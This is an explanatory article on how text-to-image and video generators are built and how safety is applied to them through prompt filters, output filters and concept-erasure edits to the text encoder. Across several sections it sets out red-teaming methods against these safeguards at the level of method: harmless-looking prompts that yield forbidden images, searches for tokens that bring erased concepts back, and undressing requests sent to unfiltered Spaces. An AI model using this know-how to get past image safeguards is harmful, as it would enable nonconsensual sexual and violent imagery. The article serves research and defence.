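# Prompt filters, text-encoder edits and concept erasure in image and video generators: why blocked concepts come back

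## How a prompt becomes an image, and where control can be applied

A text-to-image generator turns a written description into a picture. Many of the best-known ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image appears. Video generators extend the method to a sequence of frames. These models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, which contain a lot of material that a developer may not want in the output, such as nudity, the faces of real people or the style of a particular artist. Researchers use "concept" to mean anything a user can ask a generator to depict, including ordinary things such as a cat.

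Developers who want to block a concept can add filters around the model. A prompt filter checks the user's text before generation starts, and an output filter checks the finished image before the user sees it. Developers can also change the trained model so that it no longer produces the concept, which researchers call concept erasure. All of these methods work some of the time, but blocked concepts still come back. Much of the reason lies in how the models work, which is easiest to see by following a harmless prompt, "a cat on a sofa", through a model of the Stable Diffusion type. Stable Diffusion is a family of generators whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a network) anyone can download, and much of the research on erasure uses it.

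### From words to vectors

Stable Diffusion follows the design in Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues' *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). It combines three networks: a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors; an image network, which generates the image; and an autoencoder, which compresses and decompresses images.

Before the text encoder runs, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "A cat on a sofa" becomes five tokens. The tokenizer adds a start marker before them and an end marker after them, then repeats the end marker until the sequence has 77 positions. The prompt's own tokens therefore take up a few positions near the start, and most of the rest is padding. *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of sequence for "a man riding a bicycle".

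The text encoder computes one vector, or embedding, for each of the 77 places. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, this encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP computes each embedding using only the token at that place and the tokens before it. The embedding for "sofa" therefore includes information about the earlier word "cat", but "sofa" doesn't affect the embedding for "cat". The end marker's embedding draws on the whole phrase.

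CLIP's training concentrates on the end marker's embedding. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out that Stable Diffusion nevertheless passes all 77 embeddings to the image network, including many that this training shaped only indirectly. This matters for blocking a word, because a word's meaning spreads to the embeddings at other positions. When Zhang and colleagues gave the image network a single end-marker embedding without the rest of the prompt, it still produced a similar picture. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) swapped the end markers within each of 1,000 pairs of prompts. With the words of "a blue bird" and the end markers of "a brown chair", the object in the picture tended to follow the end markers, though some information from the words also came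 through.

It is less clear how much the remaining padding contributes. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports an experiment on six models in which researchers replaced the padding embeddings with blank ones and compared the images, using 500 prompts and ten images for each. The change made almost no difference in Stable Diffusion 2, but it mattered in models whose makers had trained the text encoder together with the image network. These findings are compatible if the first end marker has most of the effect and the copies after it mostly repeat its information. Either way, a developer who overwrites only the embedding for "cat" leaves information about the cat in the embeddings that follow.

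### From noise to a picture

The image network works on a compressed grid of numbers, called a latent, rather than on pixels. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, published by CompVis, the university group behind the model, describes an autoencoder that shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position. A color picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which consists of 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer.

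To train the image network, its makers take the latent of a real picture, z₀, and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here t is the step, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1, where the picture is almost clean, to nearly 0, where only noise remains. The image network takes the mixture z_t, the step t and the caption's embeddings c, and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², where ε_θ is the network's prediction.

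Generation reverses this process. The program starts with a latent filled with pure noise. It uses the image network to predict the noise, subtracts some of that prediction, and repeats these two steps, often 25 or 50 times. A separate formula, the scheduler, sets how much to subtract at each step. Finally, the second half of the autoencoder decodes the latent into pixels.

Yi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 settles overall shapes in the first steps and fills in textures later. According to them, this happens because added noise destroys fine detail before broad shapes, so the reverse process recovers the broad shapes first.

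Text enters through cross-attention layers, which occur at several depths in the image network. In such a layer each position in the latent produces a query vector, and each text embedding produces a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives each position the weighted sum of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

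Q comes from the image, K and V come from the text, and d is the length of the vectors. The query at a position where an ear is forming can match the key for "cat", and that position then takes in more of the value for "cat" than a position in the cushions does. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows these weights in Google's generator Imagen as maps, one for each word at successive steps. The maps for "bear" and "bird" show which regions each word affects. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, the start marker takes more than nine tenths of the weight on average, according to Yi and colleagues, which leaves only a small share for the words. The marker precedes every word and so carries no meaning.

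The text embeddings themselves stay the same from the first step to the last. (Several newer models use joint attention instead, in which text and image vectors rewrite each other.)

### Guidance

Cross-attention alone follows the prompt rather loosely. Generators therefore exaggerate its effect with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the image network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, written ∅. The program combines them:

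guided prediction = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + w · (ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅))

In words, it takes the prediction without the prompt and adds a multiple w of the difference that the prompt makes.

Take two of the 16,384 numbers in the latent. Suppose the predictions without the prompt are 0.20 and −0.40, and the predictions with "a cat on a sofa" are 0.30 and −0.40. With w = 7.5, the value in the tutorial Hugging Face's *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers*, the first number becomes 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. The second becomes −0.40 + 7.5 × 0 = −0.40. A nudge of 0.10 has grown to 0.75, while the place where the prompt made no difference keeps its unprompted value. Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and setting it to 0 ignores the prompt altogether. (Papers write the formula in different ways. Ho and Salimans multiply the prompted prediction by 1 + w and subtract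 w times the other, so their 6.5 is the 7.5 used here.)

One network can make predictions both with and without a caption because its makers sometimes withhold the caption during training. For versions 1-3 and 1-4 of Stable Diffusion, CompVis dropped the text in 10% of cases. In those cases the network had to learn to denoise pictures without a description, and that training included whatever the pictures showed.

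### What the image network does without the prompt

The prompt is more like a steering signal than the source of the picture. The first example in the Hugging Face tutorial is a small diffusion model with no text encoder, which turns noise into a picture of a cat because it was trained on pictures of cats. Rombach and colleagues likewise trained versions of their design on faces, churches and bedrooms without text. A general model such as Stable Diffusion can draw many things and produces a picture even from an empty prompt; the text makes that picture a cat rather than something else.

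Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, measured when this picking out happens. They ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 25 steps and swapped the prompt for an empty one partway through. When they swapped it after step 10, the picture of an astronaut on a horse came out essentially unchanged. When they instead left the prompt out of the early steps and supplied it only in the later ones, the picture changed markedly, and over a large set of captions the quality fell below that of images made without guidance. After the swap to an empty prompt, both predictions in the guidance formula use that empty prompt, so their difference is zero and only the unprompted prediction is left. For more than half of the run, then, the image network finishes the astronaut from what is already in the latent, with no word for it in the input. Yi and colleagues reached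 much the same conclusion with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and cut computation by over 25% by dropping the prompt in the later steps.

The starting latent does not have to come from a prompt either. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) added noise to a picture supplied by a user, such as a few rough strokes of color, and had a diffusion model denoise it from an intermediate step. Its models were trained on unlabeled pictures and took no text. Adding more noise made the result more realistic but less like the supplied picture, because the model's weights determined more of it. Stable Diffusion can start from a supplied picture or a half-finished latent in the same way.

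The image network's weights therefore determine what it can draw, and a prompt is one of several ways to make it draw a particular thing. If an edit only removes the link between the word "cat" and the image network, the network may still be able to complete a partly formed image of a cat.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report similar evidence in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They corrupted the embedding of a key term, such as "Van Gogh", so that the image no longer matched the caption. Then they copied in the activity of one layer at a time from an uncorrupted run and checked whether the match returned. In the text encoder, only one layer restored it, at the last token of the key term. In the image network, many layers did, with different sets for objects, styles, colors and actions, and many of these layers don't receive the text directly. The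 test finds layers whose activity is enough to restore a concept, which is not quite the same as finding where the weights store it, but the results do suggest that the image network doesn't hold a concept in a single place.

### Where control can be applied, and who can reach it

A developer can intervene at four stages along this path: the prompt, the text encoder, the image network and the finished image. How well an intervention works depends heavily on who else has access to that stage. This access differs between a hosted service, where the model runs on a company's computers, and a model with downloadable weights.

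| Place | What a developer can do there | Hosted service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Add a prompt filter | The user writes the prompt; the operator decides what reaches the model | The user writes the prompt and decides whether a filter runs |
| Text encoder | Edit its weights | Only the operator can reach it | Anyone with the files can inspect, change or replace it |
| Image network | Edit its weights | Only the operator can reach it | Anyone with the files can inspect, change or retrain it |
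| Finished image | Add an output filter | The operator can withhold an image | The user sees every image unless the user chooses to run a filter |

A user of a hosted service submits a text prompt, sometimes with a starting image, and receives an image if the checks allow it. Only the operator can access the embeddings, latents and weights. The operator can also change a filter overnight for all users at once.

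Someone who has downloaded the weights can inspect and change the parts of the generator directly. The Hugging Face tutorial loads Stable Diffusion's text encoder, image network and autoencoder as separate files and runs the denoising loop in a few lines of code, with every intermediate latent visible. Current models are also built from separate parts. Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, which uses the newer Qwen-Image as its example, lists the usual ones as a text encoder, a scheduler, an image network and an autoencoder, and shows how to attach a small set of extra weights that adds a new style. A filter is a separate program that runs beside the weights, so whoever runs the model decides whether to keep it.

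CompVis warns in its model card that the training data contains adult material and that the model is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". That leaves the mechanisms to whoever builds the product. Developers also cannot recall a model file after releasing it, and the page for version 1-1 alone showed 69,003 downloads in a single month. Much of the appeal of concept erasure for downloadable models is that it edits the weights, so the change is distributed with the file. But users who have the weights can also try to undo the edit.

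The two situations can also overlap. When a company runs a downloadable model as a hosted service, a block that restricts its customers may do little to restrict people who download the same weights elsewhere.

### Three questions that often run together

The claim that a generator "can no longer make cats" may mean that users cannot get cat images from it, that no input will make the model produce them, or that the model no longer represents cats internally. A model may meet some of these descriptions but not others.

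A hosted service can reject every prompt that mentions a cat and every image in which a classifier finds one. Its users may then get no cats, but the model behind the filters can still draw them as well as before. A developer can instead edit the image network so that the prompt "a cat on a sofa" produces an empty sofa. The edited model may still be able to produce a cat from other inputs, such as a half-finished latent that already contains one. One clear cat is enough to show that it can, but even a thousand failed attempts show only that those particular inputs did not work.

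*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between removing information from a model's parameters and suppressing it in the model's outputs. Neither guarantees the other. An output filter that catches every picture of Spiderman leaves the parameters unchanged. Conversely, a new model trained from scratch without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something very like him, because generative models can combine what they have learned into images that were not in their training data. The paper adds that nobody can look up a concept in a network and delete it like a row in a database. A developer can remove particular pictures from the training data, but "Spiderman" as a general idea is a pattern across many pictures and captions, with no agreed boundary.

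Their distinction is between parameters and outputs, so it does not by itself establish what a model represents while it runs. To find that out, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, did so in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. For a prompt about men walking on a dirt road with palm trees behind them, they could predict roughly where the men and trees would end up from the activity in the first denoising step, when the model's own best estimate of the final picture still showed nothing recognizable. The features also influenced the layout. When the researchers strengthened the feature for "apple" in one quarter of the latent and suppressed it elsewhere,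 early in the run, the apples appeared in that quarter.

So a model can represent a concept and act on it before its output shows any sign of it. Tinaz and colleagues studied an ordinary model as it generated the things in question, so we don't know from their result whether a model keeps such features after a developer has erased the concept. Finding out would require the same kind of measurement on the erased model, because that model could produce pictures without cats whether or not it kept the features.

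## The case for filters around the model

Companies that run image generators as hosted services rely heavily on filters, with good reason. An operator can change a filter without retraining the generator. Adding an entry to a word list takes minutes, and an operator can switch to a better classifier within hours once it is ready. Filters also don't change the images they allow, whereas editing the model's weights to block cats may also change its pictures of bicycles. And operators can combine several filters, so that one catches some of what another misses.

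### What each filter compares

The simplest prompt filter is a word list, which compares the characters in the prompt with those in each entry. A list that contains "cat" blocks "a cat on a sofa" but passes "a kitten on a sofa". If the filter also matches letters inside longer words, it blocks "a caterpillar on a leaf". A word list takes almost no compute to run, and anyone who can read the list can tell why it blocked a prompt.

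A text classifier is a network trained on prompts that people have labeled as allowed or forbidden. It scores the whole prompt, and the service refuses any prompt that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. Because the score depends on patterns learned from the training examples, the classifier may catch "a small furry pet that purrs", which contains no listed word. Some operators now use a language model instead to check the prompt against a written policy.

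All of these check only the text. For finished images, the original Stable Diffusion release included an output filter, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out its design in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. It relies on CLIP, which produces comparable vectors for pictures and for text. The checker computes a vector v for the finished image and compares it with 17 stored vectors, each of which stands for a sexual concept. It flags the image if, for any stored vector cᵢ,

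v · cᵢ / (‖v‖ ‖cᵢ‖) > τᵢ

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and τᵢ is the threshold for that concept. A checker for cats would store the vector for "cat" and flag any image whose vector was close enough to it. The program replaces any flagged image with a black picture.

The developers had published the checker's stored vectors but not the words they were made from. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that the checker covered sexual content but not violence or gore. It missed violent images because it had no stored vector for violence, not because the comparison failed.

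Newer output filters are more flexible. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the text, any picture the user uploads and the finished image. OpenAI trained this monitor to reason about its content policies, so a policy change doesn't necessarily require new stored vectors. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes an additional check of the uploaded picture and the prompt together, because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary instruction can together produce a malicious edit. Video gives operators more to check, and the system card for OpenAI's *Sora 2* lists frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions as well as prompts.

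### How much the layers add

OpenAI measured how much each filter contributes in Images 2.0. It wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, generated pictures from them, and used an automatic grader to decide which pictures broke its policies. The grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI took the consensus. OpenAI then counted how many of the violating pictures each filter would have stopped. It ran this test in both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about a request before generating an image.

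| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by the output filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both filters | 27 | 58 |
| Missed by both, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

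In standard mode, the output filter alone would have missed 87 violating images. Adding the prompt filter reduced that to 27. If the filters' mistakes were independent, about 20 images would have got past both (87 × 156 / 685, where 156 is the number the prompt filter missed). The actual number was somewhat higher, so an image that got past one filter was a little more likely than average to get past the other.

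In thinking mode, OpenAI trained the model to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture. This behavior is part of the generator rather than a filter around it, but operators count on it as a further layer. It cut the share of violating images by more than two thirds. But the filters caught a smaller proportion of the violating images that remained, so the share that would have reached a user was almost the same in both modes. This is probably because the trained behavior deals mostly with obvious requests, which the filters would have caught anyway.

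The card for Images 2.5 reports that violating pictures got through for 1.09% and 1.41% of adversarial prompts in its two models, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same test. These differences are small enough to be chance, and the breakdown by category is more informative. For prompts aimed at sexual content, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time. The filters blocked 89.1%, and the remaining 0.52% led to a violating picture being shown. For prompts aimed at hateful content, 87.7% ended in a safe picture and the filters blocked only 11.9%. Two categories can therefore look equally safe to users even though one depends on filters far more than the other.

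These are a company's results on its own prompts, with its own grader. The prompts also stay fixed, whereas a determined user can change a request after each refusal. But they are far more hostile than ordinary traffic, so the 1% doesn't estimate the share of all ChatGPT images that break the rules. The true share may be tiny and still matter. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the November announcement of its newest image model, reports that people create 4 billion images a week across its products. At that volume, one miss per million images would mean 4,000 misses a week.

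Google also combines several layers. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana 2, lists filtering of the training data, several kinds of safety training, and filters in the finished product (*Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, 2026). It gives no figures for how much each layer catches. Google has since begun moving Google Pics to Nano Banana 2.1, according to *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026).

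Extra layers lead to more refusals of legitimate requests. When OpenAI tested the image generator in GPT-4o in 2025, prompt and output blocking together kept 95.5% of results on an adversarial test within policy, and the system fulfilled 94.1% of permitted requests. Adding refusals by the chat model raised the share of results within policy to 97.1% but lowered the share of permitted requests fulfilled to 85.6%. So the extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe results and more than doubled the wrongful refusals.

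Even a filter with a low error rate can wrongly refuse many requests, because most requests are innocent. Suppose a service bans cats, and 1,000 of its million daily requests are for cats. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else will stop 900 requests for cats and 9,990 innocent ones. More than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes, even though it handles about 99% of all requests correctly. The claim that filters don't affect quality is true of the pictures users receive, but some users who asked for a bicycle will receive nothing.

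### What an outside test found

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at the company White Circle tested current services by sending prompts and looking at the returned images, without access to weights or filters. They first checked whether the automatic detectors that earlier studies used to count successes were accurate. Members of the team labeled about 1,300 generated images as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, then compared the detectors' verdicts with the explicit labels.

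Recall is the share of real violations that a detector finds, and precision is the share of the images it flags that are real violations. On images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3, the widely used nudity detector NudeNet had a precision of 67% but a recall of only 8%. On Nano Banana 2, its recall was 5%. The vision-language model InternVL2 found 79% to 95% of the violations, depending on the service, but only 19% to 35% of the images it flagged were real violations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when given a strict written definition of a violation, though it still missed about three in ten violations on DALL·E 3.

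Measured success rates depend heavily on the detector. The attack method RPG-RT had a reported success rate of about 31% against DALL·E 3. When White Circle reran it, 17 of 33 prompts succeeded according to NudeNet, but the stricter judge found only three violating images in 990 attempts. Three other published methods produced no violations on DALL·E 3 that a person would confirm, although they came within a few points of their reported results on the local models they were designed for. White Circle had to reproduce the attacks as best it could, because some of the original prompts and training data are private. The paper also notes that operators often patch prompts that used to work. The near-zero results probably reflect both detectors that overcounted successes in the older studies and defenses that have improved since.

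Some of White Circle's own prompts still got through. It counted a prompt as a success if a person confirmed explicit nudity in at least one of three images. The success rate reached 13% on DALL·E 3, 9% on Nano Banana 2, 3% on GPT-Image-2 (the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0) and 40% on the service Leonardo.ai. Automatic scoring alone would have given 24% for DALL·E 3, nearly twice the human-confirmed rate.

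Rates for other kinds of content were often higher. For graphic violence, White Circle estimated 5% on DALL·E 3, 21% on Nano Banana 2 and 19% on GPT-Image-2. These estimates are rougher because the team scaled down automatic scores instead of checking every image, and because people agreed less about what counts as a violation. All of these figures come from a deliberate search by specialists, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary user is likely to see.

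White Circle isolated the effect of a filter by putting OpenAI's moderation around FLUX.2, a downloadable generator, and varying the output threshold while leaving the generator unchanged. Two earlier attack methods, trained against the system with a lenient threshold, succeeded in 8% and 13% of attempts, according to the automatic judge. Both rates fell to zero under a stricter threshold, though White Circle's own method still succeeded for about 3% of prompts. An operator can therefore block known attacks by tightening the threshold, but this also blocks more innocent pictures, and a new attack may still get through.

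Output filters have similar gaps. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a set of 36,000 unsafe images and found that the classifiers they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual ones. A service that relies on an output filter to catch what its prompt filter misses needs to know its own classifier's miss rate.

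### When the prompt is harmless

A prompt filter can work perfectly and still pass a prompt that produces a forbidden image. Li, Chen and colleagues searched for such cases systematically in *ART* (2024). They collected prompts that three text detectors had passed and paired them with the resulting images that at least one of three image detectors had flagged. They then trained language models on these pairs to write new harmless-looking prompts and revise them after each picture, without access to the generator's internals. On three popular downloadable models, the system succeeded in 56%, 58% and 63% of attempts, where success meant that automatic detectors passed the prompt and flagged the image.

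White Circle's findings about detectors make those rates hard to take at face value, and the models had weaker protection than today's services. The basic effect is still plausible, because the image network fills in whatever a prompt leaves open. If training pictures with a certain mood or setting often contained blood, the network may add blood when a user asks only for the mood. A prompt filter then has no forbidden word to find, and often the user wasn't trying to get forbidden content.

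In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had obtained violent and sexualized images from the public version of ChatGPT. The researchers had made small changes to a prompt meant for humorous pictures, according to the summary in The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* notes that the changed prompts did not explicitly ask for violence or sex. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users get such images.

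OpenAI responded that it had added safeguards against that type of prompt. Filters are attractive because they allow this kind of repair. But CybersecAsia mentions disclosures as early as January 2026 and says the images appeared despite the safeguards that followed. An operator may be able to change a filter in hours, but it first has to learn about the problem and work out a rule that covers it, which seems to have taken months in this case.

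### Whether a better filter could close the gap

Some gaps may remain however good the filters become, although the theoretical argument for this concerns language models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that some language models have no efficient prompt filter that works.

The argument depends on the filter having less computing power than the model. Operators usually want this, since a filter as large as the model would roughly double the cost of every request. Suppose someone hides a request in a puzzle that takes a fixed number of computing steps to solve, which is within the model's limit but beyond the filter's. The filter cannot distinguish a puzzle containing a request for a cat from one containing a request for a bicycle, so it must either pass both or block both. Blocking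 both would also block harmless uses of such puzzles. Ball and colleagues prove a related result for output filters in some settings.

The proof shows that such models and prompts can exist. It doesn't show that any particular commercial filter will fail, and it doesn't apply if the filter can use as much computation as the model. It also has limited relevance to images. A generator like Stable Diffusion couldn't act on a locked request, because its text encoder, CLIP, can't solve puzzles. The proof is more relevant to services in which a language model reasons about the prompt before the image is generated, as in ChatGPT's thinking mode. Even there, if a person can recognize a cat in the finished picture, the cat must be visible in the pixels, where an output filter can look for it too. A filter on text may not have that advantage. For images, the theory is therefore a stronger argument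 against relying on prompt filters alone than against output filters.

### When someone else runs the model

Everything so far assumes that an operator wants the filters to run. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a July report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined whether people who set up downloadable models add filters to them. They studied Spaces, small applications that users build and host on Hugging Face so that anyone can try a model in a browser.

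Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed signs of an output filter, and most of these used the old Stable Diffusion safety checker, which has a fixed list of sexual concepts. None checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. A language model can misread code, and this method could miss a filter that runs elsewhere, such as on an outside company's server. But the models' own safeguards did not make up for the missing filters. The researchers gave nine models behind popular image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and an undisguised request to undress them, and seven complied.

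The researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests, 73% of which a classifier labeled as sexual. Most of those were requests to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in an uploaded picture.

Hugging Face's rules already prohibit sexual content without consent, and as the host it could do more to enforce them. AI Forensics' web page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes an August follow-up in which the group built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce such images. A host could use a tool like this to find and remove unfiltered applications, but it wouldn't affect someone who runs the same model at home.

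People also publish altered versions of the models themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied thousands of downloadable variants on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai, as part of research on fake images of identifiable people. Any of these variants can be distributed without the original developer's filter.

Filters control which requests reach the model and which pictures reach the user, without changing the model itself. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in standard mode, the model drew 685 violating pictures, and the filters would have withheld 658 of them. Filtering may be enough for a hosted service, but for downloadable models, much of the research tries to edit the weights instead.

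## The case for editing the text encoder

Every text prompt passes through the text encoder before it affects the picture. If an edited encoder gives "a cat on a sofa" nearly the same vectors as "a sofa", the image network receives almost no information about the cat. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) argues that editing the encoder is better than editing the image network, because the image network keeps its weights and therefore its ability to draw. It adds that people who customize generators often leave the text encoder unchanged, so one edited encoder might serve many models. Stable Diffusion's encoder is also smaller than its image network, so it is quicker to train.

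Supporters also point to evidence that an edit to the encoder can be very small, because a concept depends on a single point there.

### Causal tracing

That evidence comes from causal tracing, a method Basu and colleagues adapted from research on language models. In the test described earlier, they corrupted the embedding of a key term, restored one layer's activity at a time and checked whether the concept returned.

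They tested the 70 layers of the image network and the 24 layers of the text encoder in this way. The prompts included 168 about objects, 560 about styles, 560 about colors and 56 about actions. They judged whether a concept had returned using the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a caption, and based the cutoff on people's ratings of a small sample.

In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer restored the concept, and it did so at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh"). Self-attention layers move information between tokens. In the image network, many layers mattered. Its first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects, and a cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions.

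The single point in the encoder probably reflects how early the restoration happens as much as where the information is stored. When researchers restore a token in the first of CLIP's 12 blocks, the restored signal can still spread to later tokens in the other 11. If they restore it in the sixth block, the corrupted signal has already reached those later tokens. This hardly matters for editing, because a change at the first layer also has time to spread.

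### An edit in under a second

Basu and colleagues used the finding to build an editing method, Diff-QuickFix, which changes one matrix in that first layer. The developer chooses pairs of phrases, such as "Van Gogh" and the replacement "painting". For each pair, kᵢ is the vector that enters the matrix for the original phrase, and vᵢ is the vector that the unedited matrix W′ produces for the replacement. The new matrix W minimizes

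Σ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

The first term moves "Van Gogh" toward "painting", and the second keeps the new matrix close to the old one. This problem has an exact solution, so the method needs no training:

W = (λW′ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

With one pair and a vector k of length 1, the new output for k is (λW′k + v) / (λ + 1). If λ is 0.1, ten elevenths of that output comes from "painting" and one eleventh from "Van Gogh". An input at right angles to k gives the same output as before. If an input partly overlaps with k, its output shifts in proportion to the overlap. The edit is therefore precise, but it may miss a phrase that suggests the concept in quite different words.

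Basu and colleagues' text-encoder edit took less than a second, about 1,000 times faster than retraining the image network, and erasing Van Gogh left Monet's style largely unaffected. Erasing 50 artists at once lowered the average CLIP score, a measure of how well the pictures matched the artists' names, from 0.29 to 0.21. But the title of a famous Van Gogh painting still produced his style, even though it doesn't include his name. After they edited the encoder to replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in views of Paris.

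*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) retested the method on a wider range of concepts. It did well on styles and objects. When a style was erased, a classifier found no sign of it in 96% of pictures, and for objects the figure was 94%. The method did worse on nudity. On 931 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, the share with detected nudity fell from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the CLIP score for ordinary captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273. Lee and colleagues suggest that nudity is harder to erase because it emerges from several cues, such as posture and exposed skin, rather than one word.

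Their own method still changes only the first block of the encoder, but trains it until the encoder's final output moves away from the concept. They tested both edits by using the weights to search for text that brings the concept back. The detector NudeNet found nudity in 78% of attempts against the unedited model, 54% against Diff-QuickFix, and 19% and 23% against the two versions of the new method.

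### Training against a search

These edits start from phrases the developer has thought of. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, a method that instead searches for overlooked inputs during training. It alternates between two steps.

The inner step holds the model's weights fixed and searches for extra vectors δ which, placed before the prompt c, revive the concept:

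δ* = argmin_δ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, [δ, c]) − ε_θ₀(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here θ₀ is the original model and θ is the model being trained. The search succeeds when the edited model, given the extra vectors, predicts the same noise that the original model predicts for the erased concept.

The outer step then updates the weights to reduce

L_erase(θ, [δ*, c]) + γ · L_retain(θ)

The first term penalizes predictions that lead toward the concept, even when the reviving vectors are present. It comes from ESD, an erasure method originally built for the image network. The second term penalizes changes in the model's predictions for 243 ordinary prompts of the form "a photo of" some object. The next search runs against the updated model, and the cycle repeats 1,000 times.

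Zhang and colleagues applied the method to each network separately, so the two edits can be compared directly. To test whether the concept could be recovered, they searched, with access to the weights, for a few extra tokens to put before each prompt. They then used NudeNet to check the pictures for nudity. FID measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

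| Training method | Network edited | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Image network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Adversarial training without the second term | Image network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Image network | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

With AdvUnlearn, editing the encoder gave a much lower success rate than editing the image network, at about the same picture quality. Plain ESD on the encoder gave an even lower rate, but its FID was worse, and a model that draws everything badly will also fail to draw the erased concept. NudeNet misses many violations, as White Circle found on other generators, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the rates themselves.

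The results for harmless concepts were stronger. After AdvUnlearn erased Van Gogh's style from the encoder, the same kind of search recovered it in 2% of attempts, compared with 36% for the next best method. For churches, the rate was 6%, or three prompts out of 50, compared with 60% for ESD. AdvUnlearn's rate was 14% for parachutes, 8% for garbage trucks and 4% for tench, a fish. The unedited model produced the concept every time. Image classifiers judged the results.

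In these experiments, training only the encoder's first layer worked well for objects and styles, but for nudity the model became more robust as Zhang and colleagues trained more layers. One layer is therefore not always enough, which weakens the case for a very small edit but not the case for editing the encoder.

### Making two kinds of prompt look alike

AdvUnlearn is slow because it runs a new search in every cycle. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops the search. It starts with 50 prompts that contain the concept and pairs each with five "anchor" prompts that describe a similar scene without it. For cats, a pair might be "a cat on a sofa" and "a cushion on a sofa".

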